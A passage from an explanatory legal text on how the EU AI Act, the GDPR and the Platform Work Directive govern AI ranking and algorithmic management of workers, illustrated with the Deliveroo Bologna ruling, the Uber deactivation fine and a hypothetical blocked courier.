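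The retailer can test whether its own recruiters correct the scores or just follow them. Suppose it prepares 40 invented CVs of equal quality, picks 20 at random and lowers their scores. The recruiters then invite 14 of the 20 applicants with normal scores and 6 of the 20 with lowered ones. The invitation rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors by the method used above for impact ratios, so the recruiters are following the scores. The retailer could repeat the test with a rule that recruiters must record their own judgement before they see the ranking. If the gap shrinks, the rule is worth keeping.

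The retailer learns much less from counting how often recruiters overrule the ranker, because a low number could mean either that the ranker is good or that recruiters aren't paying attention.

### Telling workers and candidates

Before an employer uses a high-risk system at the workplace, it must inform the workers' representatives and the affected workers. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no such duty, and Yusifli (2025), in *Labour Rights and the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, regards its addition as a considerable improvement. The duty clearly applies once the ranker starts choosing supervisors, because it then affects the retailer's own staff. The duty would begin earlier if employees could apply for the sales jobs. The Act does not require the retailer to consult the representatives or obtain their consent, though national law may.

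Outside applicants are not yet workers, but a separate rule covers them. The deployer must tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. The Act does not specify when. A notice in the job advert or on the application form would be the sensible choice, because applicants who learn about the ranking system only when they are rejected can no longer point out that it may have misread their CV.

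Article 86 adds a right to an explanation when an employer bases a decision on the system's output and the decision significantly affects someone in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For example, an employer might usefully tell a shop assistant that the system ranked her 34th out of 50, that the regional manager interviewed only the first ten, and that her lack of supervisory experience counted most. "We use AI to support our decisions" would not be enough. The article gives her no right to a new decision, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

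The starting date of this right is unclear. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed parts of Chapter III but not Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and a system becomes high-risk under Article 6, which the Omnibus did postpone. An applicant who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 would therefore probably fail.

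### When the retailer becomes the provider

An employer that builds its own ranker is both provider and deployer. Under Article 25, an employer that buys a system also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk, as when a personnel department sets up a chatbot to sift CVs.

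The last of these does not fit the retailer's move from hiring to promotion, because the ranker was already high-risk, but the rule on substantial modification might. That rule covers changes that the vendor did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that alter the purpose it assessed. If the retailer connects the ranker to its appraisal records and sets it to predict who will make a good supervisor, the retailer has very likely become the provider. It would then itself have to assess the system's conformity, write the documentation and register the system.

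If the retailer uploads its employees' CVs to the unchanged software, its legal status is less certain. It may still be only a deployer, because it has changed how the system is used but not the system itself. However, it would breach a deployer's duty to follow the instructions unless they cover promotions. The safest course is to ask the vendor to extend the intended purpose and repeat its assessment before anyone uses the software to rank employees.

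When a customer becomes the provider, the amended text requires the vendor to give that customer enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The vendor may still protect its trade secrets, which could lead to disputes over how much access is enough.

### Fines

National authorities can impose fines up to these limits:

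| Breach | Large companies (whichever is higher) | Small and medium-sized companies (whichever is lower) |
|---|---|---|
| Using a banned practice, such as emotion recognition at work | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover | The same two amounts |
| Breaking the provider's or deployer's main duties | €15 million or 3% | The same two amounts |
| Giving authorities false or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | The same two amounts |

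A retailer with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million for failing to inform its workers. A vendor with 60 staff and a turnover of €20 million could pay at most €600,000 for selling a ranker that breaks the rules. Since July 2026 the lower amount has also applied to small mid-caps, except for banned practices. These are maximums, and authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected and whether the company acted deliberately.

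The second row covers breaches of Article 26, but not of the duty to support AI literacy or the right to an explanation. Penalties for breaching the last two depend mainly on national law, so an employer that ignores a request for an explanation may face very different consequences in different countries.

If the vendor also developed the general-purpose AI model that the ranker runs on, the Commission's AI Office supervises the vendor in place of the national authorities. The retailer usually stays under national supervision.

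### Systems already on the market

If the vendor had sold the first copy of the same ranker in November 2027, the exemption for existing systems would cover the retailer's copy until the design changed significantly (Cooley, 2026).

The exemption covers "operators", which the Act defines to include deployers, so the retailer and the vendor would both escape their high-risk duties. The AI Act would not require the retailer to tell applicants about the ranker or explain a rejection, though data protection and equality law would still apply. The exemption may matter more to applicants than the postponement, because the postponement ends on a known date and the exemption could last as long as the product.

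The Act defines a "substantial modification" but not a "significant change" of design. Orrick treats the two as the same. Replacing the ranker's underlying language model would probably count, and correcting a spelling mistake on the screen would not, but many updates are harder to classify. An employer that buys an older product should ask for the date of the first sale and a record of every change since. It can also require the vendor by contract to meet the high-risk standards anyway.

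### A product-safety law in the workplace

Yusifli, a doctoral researcher at the University of Luxembourg, argues that the Act cannot correct the imbalance of power between employers and workers. The Act grew out of product-safety law, so it gives duties to companies along a supply chain and treats the worker mainly as someone the product might harm. In her view, workers often have no real say in the decision to introduce AI and few ways to contest its decisions. She calls for additional rules specific to employment.

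Under the Act, the vendor's risk management covers only risks that design or technical information can reduce. It can make a system that ranks employees more accurate, but it cannot address a retailer's decision to settle promotions by the ranking without hearing from the employees concerned. A shop assistant can learn that a system ranked her and ask why she wasn't promoted, but nothing in the Act lets her or her union refuse the ranking.

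One reply is that the Act was never meant to be the only protection. Article 2(11) allows the EU and its member states to keep or adopt laws that protect workers better, and to encourage or allow collective agreements that do so. The retailer's staff could negotiate an agreement that candidates must be interviewed before a ranking can affect their promotion. This reply is convincing only where unions are strong. Yusifli similarly argues that the effect of the Act's transparency rules depends on national labour law and on how well workers are organised.

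Businesses that lobbied for a pause, by contrast, object that the burden is already heavy. The legislators partly agreed. The preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) describes the compliance burden as "heavier than expected" and adds that a strict AI literacy duty weighs particularly on smaller firms. But it attributes the heavier burden to the same delays that led to the postponement. Those delays are a fair reason to give vendors more time to prepare their documentation and tests, but a much weaker argument against stronger rights for workers, since a retailer needs no technical standard to tell its staff about a ranking system or to listen to their objections.

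## Algorithmic management and the Platform Work Directive

Algorithmic management is the use of software, with or without AI, to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers. It is most developed on food delivery and taxi platforms, where an app does much of a supervisor's job. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive for them in 2024, but workers had already challenged such software under older laws.

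### Deliveroo's ranking of riders

Until November 2020, Deliveroo's riders in Italy booked their hours for the following week every Monday. The 15% with the best scores could open the calendar at 11:00, the next 25% at 15:00, and everyone else at 17:00, when they had to choose from the hours that were left. One rider who had been in all three groups testified that he could book up to 40 hours in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second and one or two in the third. His evidence appears in the Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza* (2021), the court's order of 31 December 2020 in a case three local unions brought against the company.

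The score had two parts, reliability and participation. Reliability fell when a rider booked a session and did not log in within 15 minutes of its start. Participation depended on how often the rider was available between 8 and 10 pm from Friday to Sunday. Riders could log in only from inside the delivery zone, so anyone on strike would have had to travel to work to protect their score. They could have cancelled well in advance, but Deliveroo could then have replaced them, and the strike would have had no effect.

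Deliveroo argued that riders were self-employed, that booking was optional and that it neither knew nor wanted to know why a rider stayed away. The court found that this indifference made the system indirectly discriminatory, because it treated riders who were on strike, ill or looking after a sick child the same as riders who simply didn't turn up. Deliveroo's own witness damaged its defence by saying that staff did correct scores in two situations, after certain accidents and when the system crashed. The company could therefore take reasons into account and had chosen to ignore all the others.

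The court awarded the unions €50,000 and made Deliveroo publish the order on its website. It did not order the company to stop using the ranking, because Deliveroo had dropped it on 2 November 2020. The evidence about how the system worked is strong, since the two sides agreed on most of it, but the evidence about how much work riders lost is much thinner and rests largely on one man's experience. The unions did not have to name a rider who had lost shifts. As in the Dutch case against Meta, Deliveroo had to disprove a presumption of discrimination. It never explained exactly how it calculated the scores, and the court held this against it.

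The Court of Bologna found Deliveroo's booking system discriminatory, but some accounts name the wrong software. IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (2020) calls the discriminatory algorithm "Frank", which Deliveroo maintained was a separate program for assigning orders.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

The Uber case began in France, where 171 drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The Dutch data protection authority took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026 the authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers when it flagged suspected fraud or their ratings were too low. If the low ratings persisted,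 the block became permanent. This happened between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since ended the practice.

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits organisations from making decisions about people based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can still give their view, contest the decision, and demand that a human review it.

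A platform may score its drivers and even deactivate them, as PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) points out. Uber's decisions were unlawful because no person took part in them. The French regulator, CNIL, which worked on the case with the Dutch regulator, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). The authorities easily showed a significant effect, because a blocked driver earns nothing from the app. The Dutch regulator also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions.

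Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivation. It also says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year of the five and leaves out everyone whom the software suspended for suspected fraud, so it is a poor guide to how many people were affected. The dispute over permanent deactivation is more serious for the regulator, because if Uber can show that someone really reviewed those cases, it will have an answer to the gravest part of the decision. For the temporary suspensions, Uber would probably have to argue that a short loss of income is not significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

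The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4%. Uber has appealed, and the EDPB reported on 8 October 2026 that there was no final court decision. Two earlier Dutch fines, of €10 million and €290 million, resulted from the same French complaint, and Uber is contesting those too. A Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data is preparing a class action for compensation.

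A company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee click "approve" on every case. The Dutch data protection authority's 2025 draft guidance requires reviewers to have real power to overrule the software and to do so when justified. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a platform's score for a driver.

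In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the article from a right of the individual into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. This would let a company automate a decision even if a person could have made it. PPC Land suggests that the case against Uber would have looked different under the proposed text.

### What a platform must do under the Directive

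The Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*) applies to companies that organise paid work through a website or app and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. It covers work done in the EU wherever the platform is based. It does not cover services whose main purpose is to share assets, such as holiday flats, or to let private individuals resell goods.

If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee, whatever the contract calls them, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Each country decides which facts count as direction and control, so a courier might be presumed an employee in one country but not in another. The presumption does not apply in tax, criminal or social security proceedings unless national law extends it to them. For contracts already running on 2 December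 2026, it covers only the period from that date.

From the start of recruitment, the Platform Work Directive bars platforms from using automated systems to process data on a person's emotional or psychological state or private conversations. Platforms may not collect data while the person is off duty, infer traits such as health or union membership, or predict whether someone will exercise rights such as joining a union or striking. They may not identify people by searching a database of faces, though comparing a courier's selfie with a stored photo of the same courier is probably still allowed. The rule on emotional data, unlike the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition, would stop a platform from gauging couriers' moods from the wording of their messages.

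These bans would not have stopped Deliveroo's ranking, because its software lowered riders' scores after they had taken part in a strike rather than predicting strikes.

**Information.** The platform must tell people by their first working day which automated systems it uses, what data these rely on, how much weight the main factors carry and on what grounds it may block an account. Deliveroo would have had to disclose the weighting that it never explained in Bologna. Before a recruitment procedure begins, the platform must inform applicants about the systems used in it. It must also give notice before making changes that affect working conditions, carry out a data protection impact assessment and ask workers and their representatives for their views.

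**Regular evaluation.** At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how automated decisions have affected people, including whether they received equal treatment, and must involve workers' representatives. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, it must change the system or stop using it where necessary. Such an evaluation could have revealed the discrimination in Deliveroo's ranking if it had compared riders' scores before and after a strike. The staff who carry out the evaluation must have the authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

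Under the Platform Work Directive, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or end a person's account or contract, or make any other decision that harms them as much. This rule goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR because it has no exceptions for consent or contractual necessity and applies however long a suspension lasts. Uber's argument that its suspensions were brief would therefore not help it. The rule has no exception for emergencies either, so a platform needs someone on duty at night if it wants to be able to block a driver accused of assault.

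People who work through a platform can ask it to explain any decision that an automated system made or supported, and can talk to a contact person who understands the decision. If the platform blocks an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The person can then request a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

**Safety.** The platform must assess whether its systems cause accidents, stress or physical strain, and may not use them to put undue pressure on workers. Simet and Bacciarelli describe Human Rights Watch research in about a dozen countries, in which drivers said they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings. A safety assessment should therefore examine how refusing a job affects a worker's rating.

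A platform must inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing automated systems or substantially changing them. The representatives can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert if the cost is proportionate.

Many of these rules apply even if the person is genuinely self-employed:

| Rule | Employees | Self-employed people |
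|---|---|---|
| Banned data | Yes | Yes |
| Information on automated systems | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation every two years and human decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation, written reasons and review | Yes | Yes, except "business users" |
| Safety | Yes | No |
| Consultation on new systems | Yes | No |
| Private channel for contacting other workers | Yes | Yes |
| Protection against retaliation | Yes | Yes |

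A business user is someone who offers goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary in a commercial or professional capacity. This definition clearly fits a self-employed plumber who finds customers on a website, but less clearly fits a courier whose platform sets the price and sells the delivery to the customer. Platforms have a reason to argue that such a courier is a business user, because they would then owe the courier no review under the Directive.

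Data protection authorities enforce the rules on data and automated systems, with the same maximum fines as under the GDPR. Courts can order a platform to disclose even confidential evidence.

### A courier with low ratings

Suppose a courier works in a country that has implemented the Platform Work Directive, and her contract describes her as self-employed. Her average rating drops to 4.3, and the platform blocks her account on 1 March 2027.

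A food courier whose account has been blocked should first find out who made the decision. The software may flag her account, but a member of staff has to decide whether to block it. If the records show that one employee blocked 200 accounts in ten minutes, the platform will struggle to show that a human made the decisions. The reviewer should at least be able to see the individual ratings and what customers complained about, since a late meal may be the restaurant's fault. Customers can also be prejudiced, which can't be seen from an average score.

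The platform owes her written reasons by 1 March. "Low ratings" would hardly be enough if it had never told her that 4.5 was the minimum. If she asks for a review on 8 March, the platform must reply by 22 March. Oddly, the Directive counts the deadline for correcting a decision that infringed her rights from the day the platform adopted it. Read literally, this means the platform should have restored her account by 15 March, a week before its reply is due. Platforms would therefore be wise to review a block at once, without waiting for a request. If the platform can no longer correct the decision, it must offer compensation.

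She can also claim to be an employee. A minimum rating and the power to shut her out both suggest control. If she succeeds, national rules on dismissal will apply too, and they may protect her better than the Directive does.

Reviews are worth requesting if platforms often make mistakes, and some evidence suggests that they do. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. These are workers' own reports from one US state, so they are a poor guide to the error rate in Europe.

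### What the AI Act would add

An AI system that evaluates the courier will normally be high-risk under point 4(b), though the high-risk duties will not yet apply in March 2027. Most of the requirements the Act adds apply before anyone is blocked, when the provider, which may be the platform itself, tests and documents the system. The Act's right to an explanation adds little for this courier, because she already has one under the Directive. It could matter more to the self-employed plumber, who has no such right under the Directive.

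The AI Act does not apply to software that is not AI, such as a program that only averages a worker's last 100 ratings and flags any average below 4.5. Deliveroo's scores, which counted missed sessions and weekend evenings, may have been no more sophisticated. A platform can therefore avoid the Act by replacing a complex model with a simple formula, but the Platform Work Directive covers automated systems of any kind and still requires a person to make every decision to block an account.

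### Which countries have passed the law

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to transpose the Directive into national law. Only four did so in time, according to Stawiska's (2026) report for EUobserver. Haász (2026), summarising that report for the Hungarian news site 444, names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia partly comply.

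Simet and Bacciarelli reported the day before the deadline that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. France had said that it would be late. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reported that the Commission urged governments on the day of the deadline to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can also take them to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for transposing the whistle-blower directive late. Such fines put pressure on governments but do not compensate workers.

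A courier in Germany who is blocked by a platform cannot sue it simply for breaking the Directive, because under settled case law of the Court of Justice, a directive binds the state and an individual cannot enforce it directly against a private company. Now that the deadline for implementing the Directive has passed, national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The courier may also be able to claim compensation from the state, but she would have to prove that its failure to implement the Directive caused her loss.

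The GDPR is more useful in the meantime, because it applies directly in every member state. The courier can ask the platform for her data and an explanation of the automated decision, and the platform must normally reply within a month. She can also complain to the data protection authority if no person was involved in the decision. The Uber drivers relied on the same law, though their complaint took six years to produce this fine. Equality law also applies, as it did in Bologna.

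National courts can decide that someone is an employee without relying on the Directive's presumption of employment. Spain's Supreme Court did so for Glovo's riders in 2020, and the Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million from the company in contributions and fines. Workers elsewhere may have to prove that they are employees without the help of the new presumption. A country that passes its law late will also have to decide whether the presumption applies retroactively from 2 December 2026.

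Unions warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws, according to Stawiska. The Directive does not allow states to use it to justify lowering the general level of protection that platform workers already have.

### Ordinary workplaces

The Directive would not apply to a supermarket that ranked its staff for shifts exactly as Deliveroo ranked its riders, because a supermarket is not a digital labour platform. Its employees could still rely on the Bologna court's reasoning, which was based on equality law, and on their rights under the GDPR, national labour law and, if the software is AI, the AI Act. But they would not have the Directive's right to a written answer within two weeks, and the supermarket would not have to evaluate the system with their representatives every two years.

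The gap matters most for decisions short of dismissal. If a manager properly reviews the ranking before approving the rota, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, and if the ranking is a simple formula, the AI Act does not apply either. An employee who loses ten hours a week after an illness would then have to prove discrimination or find a remedy in national law.

The Commission's planned Quality Jobs Act, which was not yet law in early December 2026, could extend protection to these workplaces. The Commission began consulting unions and employers in December 2025 on subjects including algorithmic management. The European Trade Union Confederation wants binding rules that keep people in charge of decisions about workers. BusinessEurope, which represents employers, opposes new legislation and argues that existing law is sufficient. This argument is more convincing for dismissals, which national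 law already regulates closely, than for allocating shifts.
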